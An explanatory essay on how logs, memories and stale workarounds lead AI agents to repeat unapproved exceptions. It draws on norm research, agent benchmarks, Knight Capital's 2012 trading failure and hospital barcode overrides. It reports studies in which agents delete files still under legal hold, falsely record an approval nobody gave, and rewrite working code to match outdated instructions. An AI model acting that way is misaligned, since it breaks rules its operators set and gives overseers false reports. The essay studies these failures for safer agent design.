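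In the same way, agents' memory can make a practice look more common than it is. An agent may write a note when it skips the scan but have nothing unusual to record when it runs it. A memory store could therefore hold a dozen notes about skipped scans and none about the hundreds of releases that followed the procedure.

### What is common and what is approved

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). People follow descriptive norms because a common action is probably a sensible one, and injunctive norms because they expect others to reward or punish them. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what others approve of.

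The theory's main claim is that a norm guides behaviour mostly when a person is paying attention to it. If the two norms conflict, behaviour should move towards whichever one has the person's attention. To test this, the researchers put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. The garage was either clean or full of litter, and in half the cases a member of the team dropped a handbill in front of the driver to draw attention to the floor. Without that prompt, 14% of drivers littered in the clean garage and 32% in the littered one. With it, the figures were 6% and 54%.

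In the clean garage, littering fell after drivers saw someone litter, although the fall was not significant by itself. If the drivers had simply been imitating that person, it would have risen. A second study, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, found a similar dip. On a clean path, 18% of visitors dropped a handbill, compared with 10% when one handbill was already on the ground and about 40% when there were many. To explain the dip, the researchers proposed that a single piece of litter makes people notice how clean the rest of the path is.

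This part of the theory has not held up well. *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments and an online one, with 1,798 participants in total. People again littered less in clean places than in littered ones, but a single piece of litter led to as much littering as a fully littered setting. The second result is more worrying for agents, because drift usually begins with one exception in an otherwise clean record.

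### Twelve bypasses and three explanations

An agent reading a log has less guidance than a visitor to the park, who at least knows that taking wood is forbidden. A log is almost entirely descriptive. It lists actions and results but rarely includes the reasons for exceptions or any approvals, which people tend to give in a meeting, a chat or a separate ticket.

The theory of human conformity only partly applies to an agent that reads a log by itself, because the agent has no group to please. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) draws on an old distinction in psychology between conforming to gain a group's acceptance and using the group's answers as information. A log would mostly influence an agent in the second way, as evidence of what works.

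Suppose the release log for one quarter lists 40 releases, and twelve of them have the entry "scan skipped, release succeeded". At least three histories could have produced those entries:

- **Permitted:** The security lead approved the twelve releases in a ticket while the scanner was broken.
- **Tolerated:** The lead saw the skipped scans in a weekly report and disliked them, but decided not to argue until a new scanner arrived.
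- **Unnoticed:** Nobody read the log, and the lead would have stopped the practice at once.

An agent preparing the next release should act differently in each case. If the lead permitted the bypasses, the agent needs to find out whether the scanner is still broken. If the lead only tolerated them, the agent should ask before skipping the scan again. If nobody noticed them, the agent should run the scan and report the twelve earlier bypasses. A thirteenth bypass would not show which explanation is right, because it fits all of them. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether people follow a custom because they believe it is binding.

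### Whether models tell the difference

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed sound advice with misleading entries. The benchmark has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and transport, and 83 tasks that require tools. Each case runs for three rounds, and the agent's response is added to its memory after every round.

In the first round of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27.3% of the time without memory and 67.0% with it. An older Qwen model's rate rose from 50.5% to 85.2%. One pattern Xie and colleagues found in the answers was "normalized violations", in which an agent treats a risky act as normal because its memories present it as common or accepted. Their example is driving in the emergency lane during rush hour.

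The phrase "common or accepted" combines a descriptive norm with an injunctive one, so this pattern cannot show which of them misled the agents. Believing a false statement that something is allowed is a different mistake from inferring permission from frequency. The results for tool tasks are also less clear. Two Qwen models had nearly the same unsafe rates on these tasks with and without the misleading memories. In the first round, one model acted unsafely in 78.3% of cases without memory and 77.1% with it.

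Feedback had a clearer effect. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, GPT-5's unsafe rate on the questions rose from 49% in the first round to 78% in the third, compared with 59% in the third round without feedback. Telling agents to be critical of their memories reduced unsafe answers to the questions but had little effect on the tool tasks. Giving them a tool to correct misleading memories usually worked better, although most models got worse at spotting those memories over the three rounds.

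*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because every decision in the agent's history was correct. The researchers studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. In one set of tasks, the agent receives ten requests to delete files. It must not delete the seventh, which is under a legal hold, an order to preserve it. The two versions of the task differ only in the third file, which is either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct in both. Other tasks involved refunds above an approval limit and software packages still in use.

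One correctly granted exception made later violations more common in all 13 models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the worst affected, committed a violation in 5.5% of runs after an ordinary item and 52.9% after the exception. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. The effect was small in some models, and in two it was not statistically significant. Seed-OSS-36B, for example, went from no violations in 1,536 runs to four.

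To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the history so that the agent appeared to have skipped the earlier file instead of deleting it. The agent was then more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. The agents were evidently repeating their decision on the similar file without checking the new file's status.

The models also seemed to believe the new action was allowed. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models questioned wrote "ALLOWED" before breaking the rule. One agent deleted a file that was still on hold and wrote in its summary, "No legal hold conflicts encountered", adding that the legal department had released the tagged files. If a memory system saved that summary, a later agent would find a record of an approval that nobody gave.

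All 13 models are small enough to run on one graphics processor, and in the main experiment they could not reason before answering. The published rates come from the sampling settings that showed the largest effect for each model. However, four models that could reason showed the same pattern in a telecom support benchmark. After correctly lifting one suspension on a phone line, they were more likely to lift another that the rules did not allow them to lift.

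In *MemEvoBench* and in Tian and colleagues' tests, the agents already had some idea of the rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a rule from how a group behaves. A newcomer answered exam questions alongside two established agents, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 rules were deliberately arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Even strong models largely failed to learn the rules from a memory of earlier discussions, so the researchers added a component that studied the group and edited the newcomer's messages to fit.

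In the main test, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The components copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best tended to copy the most habits. One component wrote that the rule required four markers, when the group enforced only one. Components that also looked at which messages the group had rejected copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

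Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and added long habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for the rest of the message. The strongest model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since one member's habit is a large part of what a newcomer sees in a group with two established members. But a single habit can also be a large part of what an agent sees in a short log.

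Models may also blend what is usually done with what should be done before they read any log. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that when models pick a typical value, their answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asks models separately what observers of a violation would do and what they should do. Developers could test an agent on a log in the same way, by asking whether the next agent would probably skip the scan and whether it would be allowed to.

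### When practice is good evidence

An agent that ignored practice altogether would also make mistakes, because written procedures leave out much of what people know and want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that a robot can learn some of this from the state of a room that people have been living in. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

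Their method considers different sets of preferences, θ, that Alice might have. For each, it calculates the probability of the state the robot finds, s₀, by adding up every past sequence of actions, h, that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σₕ p(h, s₀ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most probable. If Alice did not care about vases, some of her likely routes would have gone through this vase, so finding it intact would be less probable. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. Without being asked, it also picked apples after seeing two in a basket and put a fresh battery in a toy train. Under two simpler methods that penalized it for disturbing its surroundings, the robot left the vase intact but did not pick the apples.

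The method failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route. She would not have broken it whatever her preferences were, so finding it intact was no evidence of them, and the robot walked through the vase. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it. The experiments also assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and an agent in a real company does not know this.

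The same reasoning applies to the twelve skipped scans. The lead's silence suggests approval only if the lead would probably have objected otherwise. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the lead approved the practice or did not. Let s be the chance that any one unapproved bypass would have led to a visible objection. If the twelve chances are independent, the probability of approval after twelve bypasses without an objection is

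P(approved) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)¹²)

| Chance of an objection to each unapproved bypass | Probability that the lead approved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 20% | 94% |

Twelve bypasses are no more informative than one if nobody reads the log, or if the lead sees every bypass but never complains. Even the last row overstates how informative they are, because the chances are rarely independent. For example, a lead on leave for a month misses all twelve.

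Existing practice is also better evidence of what a team wants when people with authority created it. Shah and colleagues' robot learns from a room that Alice arranged before the robot arrived. But after agents have worked on a software project for a few months, the project partly reflects their own shortcuts. A new agent that tries to infer the team's wishes from it may just learn what earlier agents found convenient.

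The harm a mistake could do also matters. An agent that wrongly infers that it should avoid a vase takes a longer route, but one that wrongly infers that it may skip a scan could release a security flaw. An agent can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence from past practice for adding a precaution than for dropping a required one. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the instructions, a robot could tell Alice and ask her what she wants.

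### Labels that would settle the question

A team could avoid most of this guesswork by labelling its records of departures from procedure. Three labels would cover the release example:

| Label | What it should state | What a later agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Who allowed the action, and for which tasks | Repeat it for those tasks |
| Exception | The rule that still applies, and why this case differed | Follow the rule unless someone grants a new exception |
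| Expired | When the permission ended, and why | Follow the rule, and use the record only to investigate |

If the lead permitted the twelve releases because the scanner was broken, each should carry the exception label and a link to the ticket. If the lead only tolerated them, having to choose a label would force a decision. Agents should treat a bypass without a label only as something that happened. They could still use the record to diagnose a fault, and the number of unlabelled bypasses would be worth reporting to the lead.

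Tian and colleagues' experiments suggest that labels can work but their position matters. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect of the earlier exception in every model tested. This worked better than repeating the rule where the researchers compared the two. But the history already included a notice that the hold on the earlier file had been lifted, and agents still treated that file as a precedent. A label on the old release may therefore not be enough. The release system should also show the current release's status, for example "scan required, no exception in force".

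Tian and colleagues point out that a status field gives the agent the answer, so someone has to supply it and keep it correct. They also trained the models on the decisions of a model that the exceptions barely affected, which restored the safe rate to nearly 100% without a status field. This training might suit a stable rule such as a legal hold, but an agent can't learn from training whether somebody repaired the scanner this morning.

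Approval labels should come from the system in which the lead grants approvals, and agents should not be able to write them, since the agent that skipped the scan might sincerely record that it had permission. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that agents cited a stored document that looked like a policy as authority in 59 of 65 valid cases. Agents could find the word "approved" in a memory note just as persuasive.

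## Temporary fixes that stay in software: Knight Capital's unused code

In software, an expired permission can still do harm because old code and settings often remain usable long after anyone needs them. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market through a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

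### A retired function and a reused flag

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where a flag on an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the share counter earlier in the router's code so another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg no longer had a working way to stop sending orders, but nobody retested it.

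In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the old flag to activate the new code. A technician copied the new code to the servers in stages but missed one of the eight. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg. No second person checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

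On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at 8:01. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions. It also paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

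Power Peg was leftover code that Knight had built as an ordinary feature, not as a patch, and meant to delete in 2012. The case is still relevant to temporary fixes because it shows that code can become dangerous while nobody is using it. If Knight had been running Power Peg every day in 2005, the missing counter would probably have caused trouble at once. Nobody ran it, so the years without an incident were no evidence that it was safe. An agent's skill library can also hold unused procedures, and an agent might retrieve one years after the systems around it have changed.

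According to the SEC, a second check of the installation, a retest in 2005 or proper monitoring of the emails could have prevented the incident. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight could have reviewed its controls after a smaller incident in October 2011, when test data left over from a weekend exercise generated false price quotes on the Monday and cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

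### Shortcuts that developers admit

Developers often mark a temporary fix with a code comment, such as "TODO: fix this properly" or "HACK: temporary workaround". Researchers call these comments self-admitted technical debt, where "debt" means the later work that a shortcut creates. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) traced these comments through the histories of 477 Python projects, 159 of each type in the table.

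| Type of project | Share of comments that admit a shortcut | Median survival | Removed | Removed, if the first in its file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on language models | 3.95% | 553 days | 49.1% | 4.2% |
| Other machine learning | 4.10% | 401 days | 53.9% | 2.8% |
| Other software | 3.23% | 776 days | 55.8% | 4.2% |

Developers removed about half of these comments, but almost never the first one in a file. Selvanayagam and colleagues suggest that early shortcuts become part of the structure that later code builds on. The figures depend on an error-prone automatic detector. When the researchers read 377 of the comments it had flagged, 44% contained no admission of a shortcut.

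Other studies give quite different lifespans. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues found medians of about 18 to 172 days in five open-source projects in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports a median of more than 278 days and a mean of about 690. Those figures cover only comments that developers eventually removed, so they understate how long shortcuts last. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) found that, of the different types of shortcut, developers were slowest to remove those made for compatibility.

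Maldonado and colleagues also found that most of the removed comments were deleted by the developers who wrote them. However, a comment can disappear without anyone repairing the code. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, examined 1,691 removals in the same five projects. In 736 of them (44%), the whole method or class containing the shortcut disappeared, so the removal was probably accidental. In another 779 (46%), developers changed the method, which may or may not have fixed the problem. In the remaining 176 (10%), they deleted the comment and left the code as it was. Some of those comments were out of date, but in other cases the developers had decided to keep the shortcut, and the next reader would no longer know it was a shortcut. Developers mentioned only about 8% of all the removals in the message describing the change.

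Many shortcuts may be harmless. *Examining the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality*, by Wehaibi, Shihab and Guerrouj, found no clear relationship between admitted shortcuts and defects. Studies of admitted shortcuts count only those that developers chose to mark, so they could miss a skip flag that an agent adds without a comment.

### Why a temporary fix stays

A successful workaround removes the symptom that would have prompted a proper repair. Once the release script skips the security scan, the timeouts stop, and so do the complaints that might have led someone to fix the scanner.

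A fix can also hide the cause of a problem. *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app whose AI coding agent had added database triggers, which are small procedures that run automatically when a row changes. These triggers set each post's "last updated" time. After a faulty change corrupted the app's timestamps, Meiklejohn ran several repairs. Each one set off the triggers, which marked every repaired row as newly updated, so week-old posts appeared in users' feeds as if someone had just edited them. Every repair worked as intended while "erasing the evidence" that no user had touched the rows.

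Meanwhile, other parts of the system come to depend on the fix. A team that has been releasing software without a scan may promise customers same-day repairs, and restoring the scan would break that promise. By 2005, Knight's share counter had a second use, and the change made for that use disabled the old function.

Finally, people forget the reason for a fix while its text remains. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) analysed 341,852 statements from the instruction files of about 6,000 popular projects and estimated that 74.0% of directives give no reason. Only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) used a stricter count and found that 0.9% of instructions record why somebody added them. A reason such as "for consistency" would presumably count in the first study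 but not in the second.

### Instruction files that keep growing

Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. *Agent READMEs* likewise found that developers mostly made small additions and deleted very little. In Chakrabarti's data, two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, where a single commit (a saved set of changes) removed at least 75% of a file's instructions. After these rewrites, the files grew again, faster than before.

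Chakrabarti's explanation is that deleting an instruction safely requires knowing why it is there. If a is the instruction's age in commits, the chance that somebody deletes it at that age is roughly

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed. If ρ(a) shrinks by a constant factor with each commit, deletions become rare so quickly that a fixed share of instructions, S∞, is never deleted. If people add A instructions per commit, a file will hold about A × S∞ × t instructions after t commits, so it grows without limit even if the project's needs stay the same. Fitted to the data, the model implies that the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits and that 74.5% of instructions would remain indefinitely if nobody rewrote the whole file.

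The study did not measure what maintainers remembered, so forgetting is inferred from the pattern of deletions. Old instructions might also survive because they are useful. Chakrabarti tested a related explanation, that weak instructions are deleted early, and found that it fitted the data worse. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as those written by others, as expected if knowing why an instruction was added makes it easier to delete.

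More capable agents may make the growth worse. In a simulation with no record of reasons, Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt ended up 1.7 times as long as the reference version, compared with 3.1 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and 6.7 times for Claude Opus 5.

Some entries become outdated, but others contain rules that the code already breaks when they are written. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One file forbade a particular library in business code that already imported it in 107 places, and the number had not changed by the end of the study. In another project, a rule stated that the team was "actively removing" a library, and the number of uses did fall, from 132 to 74. A new developer who noticed such a contradiction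 could ask a colleague, but an agent working alone has to choose between following the rule and following the existing code.

File locations were better maintained. When code moved, developers or their agents corrected 61% of the outdated locations, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to stay wrong, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. If nobody updates an instruction when the code changes, there may be no later reminder to do it.

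### When agents maintain the code

A person who finds an odd setting may leave it alone, but an agent can copy it into every new file it writes or, worse, undo a repair. In Xu and Wu's experiment, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines of code, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. If a team removed the skip flag from its release script but forgot the line recommending it in the instruction file, an agent might put the flag back. Deleting that line may not be enough either, because a memory system can derive the rule again from stored runs.

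It is less clear whether agents break written rules more often than people do. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* compared 7,480 commits and found new violations in 0.29% of those that agents helped with and 0.16% of the others. That difference is based on 14 violations and is not statistically significant. Agents also took part in only 2 of the 29 commits that removed existing violations, when about 7 would have matched their share of the work. This is consistent with agents leaving old patterns in place, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

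None of these studies documents a real incident in which an agent preserved a stale workaround and caused damage. The closest examples from large projects are two outdated files for agents, and Xu and Wu report no harm from either. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, an interface library, a skill file still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an instruction file in the Codex project included a step to update a document that had already been deleted. Meiklejohn's triggers did cause damage, but they were an agent's original shortcut, not an old workaround it had inherited.

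Runbooks carry a similar risk. A standard first step when a new release fails is to undo the latest change, as Knight's staff did. An agent following a runbook with that step could have removed the new code from all seven servers within seconds. With a safer runbook, the agent would first disconnect the router from the market, then check what the older version would do before restoring it.

### Expiry dates, owners and reasons

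If a workaround has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to keep it. In the release example, the team could allow the skip flag until midnight, after which the release system would reject it. If the scanner were still broken the next day, somebody would have to renew the exception and explain why. None of the studies tests this remedy, so readers have to judge its value from how temporary fixes fail.

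A reminder alone would probably achieve little. Knight's 97 emails were accurate and arrived up to an hour and a half before trading began, but nobody acted on them. An overdue exception should therefore block new releases rather than stop the running service, because shutting down a live system at midnight could cause an outage. People may also start renewing exceptions out of habit, so the system should count renewals and send repeated ones to someone more senior.

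When a workaround is needed only until a particular event, a program can check whether that event has happened. Selvanayagam and colleagues quote the comment "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated". Accelerate is a software library, and a program can read its version number. *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2025) cites a framework for writing such comments in executable form, as a trigger and an action. For the skip flag, the trigger would be the first scan to finish without timing out.

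An expiry date on Power Peg might have led Knight to delete it before 2005. But the deletion would have had to reach every server, and the 2012 incident began when the replacement code missed one. An expiry date therefore needs a follow-up check that the old code is gone. Retiring the flag along with the function would also have helped, because a flag with a new name would probably not have started Power Peg on the eighth server.

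An exception also needs an owner, which should be a person or a team even if an agent wrote the fix. Developers mostly clean up their own shortcuts, but an agent's session ends, so the agent may not be there to do it.

The evidence for recording reasons is stronger. In Chakrabarti's simulation, one model maintained a prompt for another and received only vague reports of what had gone wrong. In one version, it could attach a comment to each instruction to record which failure had prompted it and whether it had helped. The model doing the tasks never saw these comments. After 51 rounds, prompts maintained without comments had about three times as many instructions as the reference prompt, while those with comments were only 1.4% longer. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference prompt, so the comments kept the prompts short but did not make them more effective.

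When maintainers received comments from unrelated tasks, they kept their prompts just as short, but the share of requirements they met fell by 5.1 percentage points. Any explanation seems to make deletion easier, but it has to be correct to make deletion safer.

For the skip flag, the acting agent should see the comment too, so that it can check whether the exception still applies.

### Removing a rule nobody can explain

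An unexplained rule may still be needed. After the night of the timestamp repairs, Meiklejohn added a rule to the project's instruction file forbidding all database triggers. Nothing in the current code shows why, and a later agent might reasonably consider the rule excessive. But Meiklejohn expects that without such rules, the next model would make the same mistakes on its first attempt.

Chakrabarti measured the harm from deletion in 11 real projects whose maintainers had rewritten their instruction files. Judges assessed whether an agent's work on typical tasks satisfied 680 instructions.

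| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by an agent without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by an agent with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The agent without reasons deleted only about seven instructions per file, yet did as badly as the maintainers, who had deleted about 84. Deleting a few of the wrong rules can apparently do as much harm as deleting most of the file. The agent with reasons deleted more and did better, even though another model had reconstructed those reasons afterwards from the project's history. A team that never wrote down its reasons may therefore be able to recover some of them. The test was small and measured instruction-following, not whether anything important broke.

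Testing deletions one at a time does not remove the risk. If two rules prevent the same fault, removing either one appears harmless, and the fault returns only when both are gone. Checking every combination of n rules would take 2ⁿ tests, which is more than a thousand for ten rules.

Before deleting a rule, Meiklejohn asks whether it refers to a specific past event and whether the effort it requires grows with the amount of work or only with how often someone attempts the risky action. Meiklejohn deleted a requirement that agents file written proof of testing with every change. It had caught nothing in its last hundred runs that the ordinary tests would have missed. These questions work less well for the security scan, which takes time on every release and may never have been a response to a particular incident. A hundred clean scans would not justify dropping it unless another check could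 catch the same vulnerabilities.

Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-related instructions from automatic pruning. Exceptions to a safety rule, such as the skip flag, should instead expire unless somebody renews them, because the protection returns when they lapse. The requirement to scan should stay until somebody with the authority to remove it has found out what it protects.

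## Official procedure and actual practice: logged workarounds in hospital medication

Hospitals had detailed logs of staff bypassing a required check long before AI agents existed. In many hospitals, a nurse must scan the barcodes on each medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. A computer compares the scans with the patient's prescriptions and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match. The nurse can override the system by giving a reason, and the system logs every warning and override.

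Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode systems for administering medication at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They made 62 structured observations, shadowed and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, and read one month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another seven, they did something the procedure did not allow, such as muting the alarm. In the last, they recorded a dose as given before the patient had taken it.

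Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses and for 4.2% of about 142,000 patient identifications. These figures do not measure how common workarounds were. Some overrides were unavoidable because a barcode was torn, and many workarounds needed no override. Koppel and colleagues list the override logs as a source for only three of the 15 kinds of workaround. They learned of the other 12 by watching and talking to people.

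### A wristband on the doorframe

Some nurses kept copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorframes, computer carts or supply cupboards, or wore several on a belt ring. A nurse could scan a copy instead of the wristband, and the computer would confirm the patient's identity even if the nurse then walked to the wrong bed.

Nurses had good reasons to do this. The computer sat on a cart that was sometimes too big for the room, or had to stay plugged into a hall socket because its battery was unreliable. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and scanning one at night could mean waking a patient who needed sleep. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it. A copy on the doorframe let the nurse deliver the medicine on time. Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes of workarounds and found no malice behind any of them.

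The check these nurses bypassed was useful. In one later year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 warnings apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, or nearly four for every thousand scans. The study did not measure harm, so it cannot show how many patients received the wrong medicine because of a copied barcode. Years later, *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported that scanning rates were still low in many hospitals.

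### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is how managers and designers believe people do a job, from work-as-done, which is how they actually do it. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel popularized these terms, but French-speaking ergonomists had been distinguishing the prescribed task from the actual activity since the 1950s.

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety I to Safety II*, argue that an organization that studies only its failures will miss how everyday actions keep people safe. They recommend also studying frequent, ordinary work that goes well. No procedure can anticipate every flat battery or sleeping patient, so people adjust, and the work often succeeds because they do. A gap between procedure and practice is therefore not a fault in itself, and counting only departures from the procedure assumes that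 the procedure was right.

This fairly describes a nurse who gives an urgent drug before scanning it, but it is harder to apply to the copied barcode. The nurse is nearly always at the right bed, where the copy works as well as the wristband. If the scanner would catch a mistake fewer than four times in a thousand, a nurse could use the copy for months without seeing it fail. An organization that learns from what usually goes well could easily conclude that the copy is a good idea.

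### Measuring the gap

Conformance checking measures how far practice departs from a procedure. It belongs to process mining, a field that uses event logs to study how organizations work. An event log records the steps of each case in order. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), the method needs an event log and a model of the intended process. It finds where each recorded case, called a trace, breaks the model's rules, and gives the trace a fitness score.

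The most common technique, alignment, pairs the recorded steps with the prescribed ones. Suppose the procedure for giving a medicine has five steps and a nurse skips the wristband scan:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Scan own badge | Scan drug | Scan wristband | Give drug | Record dose |
| Log | Scan own badge | Scan drug | (nothing) | Give drug | Record dose |
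| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each unmatched step costs 1, whether it is missing from the log or from the procedure. Other pairings are possible. For example, a program could match only the first two steps and count everything after them as unmatched, at a cost of five. The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost, which here is 1. A common formula for fitness is

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched)

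If nothing matched, all four recorded steps and all five prescribed steps would be unmatched, for a total of 9. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. If a nurse scanned a copy on the doorframe, the fitness would be 1, because the log would contain all five steps.

An average can also make a common workaround look negligible. If a tenth of all traces lacked the wristband scan and the rest were perfect, the whole log would score about 0.99. An analyst would need to count how often each step was missing to notice that staff kept skipping the same one.

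One remedy is to give important steps more weight. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this for AI agents. Their program checks a trajectory against a set of rules, such as that a search must come before the answer, and calculates

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

If each of the five steps has one rule and all the rules have equal weight, skipping the wristband scan gives a score of 0.8. If the wristband rule has a weight of 6 and the others 1 each, the score is 0.4. Somebody has to choose the weights, so the score partly reflects that person's view of which steps matter.

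Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks in which agents had to call simple arithmetic tools in a set order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94% of the time, but its average compliance score was only 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87, but answered correctly only 43% of the time. When the compliance score made up half the reward in training a small Qwen model, the model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%. Elkoussy and Perez warn that perfect compliance with a harmful procedure does not make the procedure safe.

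A low score does not show who is at fault either. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) notes that deviations may be inefficiencies, breaches of regulations, or good practices that nobody thought of when designing the process.

### What complete logging changes

Koppel and colleagues had to follow nurses around to find most of the workarounds. The hospital's computer recorded only what passed through the scanner, whereas agents' trajectories already list every tool call. An engineer could search thousands of trajectories in minutes for releases without a security scan. But even a complete record of actions leaves three problems.

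A log can show what someone did without showing why. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides (77%), the hospital logs recorded only that the barcode would not scan. The fault could have been in the barcode, the scanner or something else, and each would need a different repair. Similarly, an agent's log might contain "scan timed out" for every release without showing whether the scanner was broken or the agent had set the time limit too low.

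The recorded explanation may also be false. Nurses had to give a reason for each override, often from a fixed list, and Koppel and colleagues treat these entries as stated reasons rather than established causes. The recorded dose could also be wrong, because a nurse who had only half the dose sometimes scanned the same package twice to record a full one. Agents can also write false explanations. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, an agent recorded a legal approval that nobody had given.

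Turning agents' logs into comparable steps adds further errors. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads the sessions, invents a set of activity labels, and assigns one to each turn. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, found that one set of logs recorded adding a song to a playlist and removing one as the same action, so the logs didn't show which the agent had done. A mismatch between a log and a procedure may therefore come from faulty recording rather than a departure from the procedure. *In System Alignments we Trust!* (2025) argues that what an alignment between a log and a model shows about reality depends on how far the analyst trusts each of them.

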